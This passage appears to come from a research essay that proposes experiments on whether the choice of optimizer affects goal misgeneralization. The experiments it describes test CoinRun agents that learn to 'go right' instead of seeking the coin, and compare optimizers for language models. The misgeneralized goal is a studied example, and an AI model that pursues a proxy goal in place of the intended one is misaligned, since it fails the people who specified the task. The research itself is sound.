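Researchers should fix the goal tests in advance, because if they tried dozens of unusual levels, they would probably find some on which two optimizers differed by chance. A reasonable set would include levels with the coin at random places, with the coin to the left of the starting point, with no coin, and with an end wall that the agent can pass through. Each test would also record whether the agent still avoided obstacles, because an agent that keeps dying has lost a capability, and its failure is little evidence about its goal.

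The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 50% of agents trained with one optimizer mainly seek the coin, compared with 30% for another. Detecting this difference 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance threshold, would take about 93 runs per optimizer. If the shares were 70% and 10%, about ten runs per optimizer would be enough. Repeated runs would also measure how much results vary between seeds with the same optimizer, a baseline that many comparisons of predictions have lacked.

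To judge whether an optimizer effect was large, researchers could compare it with the effects of other changes, such as adding randomly placed coins or changing the training objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) changes the objective to one based on regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. If going right fails completely on 1% of levels, an agent that always goes right still gets 99% of the best average reward, but its regret on those levels is the maximum possible. Training that concentrates on the levels with the most regret therefore strongly encourages the agent to learn the difference between going right and getting the coin. In grid worlds, such methods resisted goal misgeneralization better than standard training on randomly varied levels, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. If changing the optimizer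 moved the share of coin-seeking agents by two points and changing the objective moved it by fifty, designers would have more reason to work on the objective.

A positive result in CoinRun would not show whether the effect extends to large models. A language-model experiment would pretrain one model with AdamW and another with Muon on the same text, then use reinforcement learning to train copies of each model with each optimizer on a task that rewards two goals equally. Comparing the four combinations would separate the effect of each optimizer from the effect of switching between them. SGD trains language models poorly from scratch, but *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) describes it as surprisingly strong for reinforcement learning in language models, so it could be a third option for that stage.
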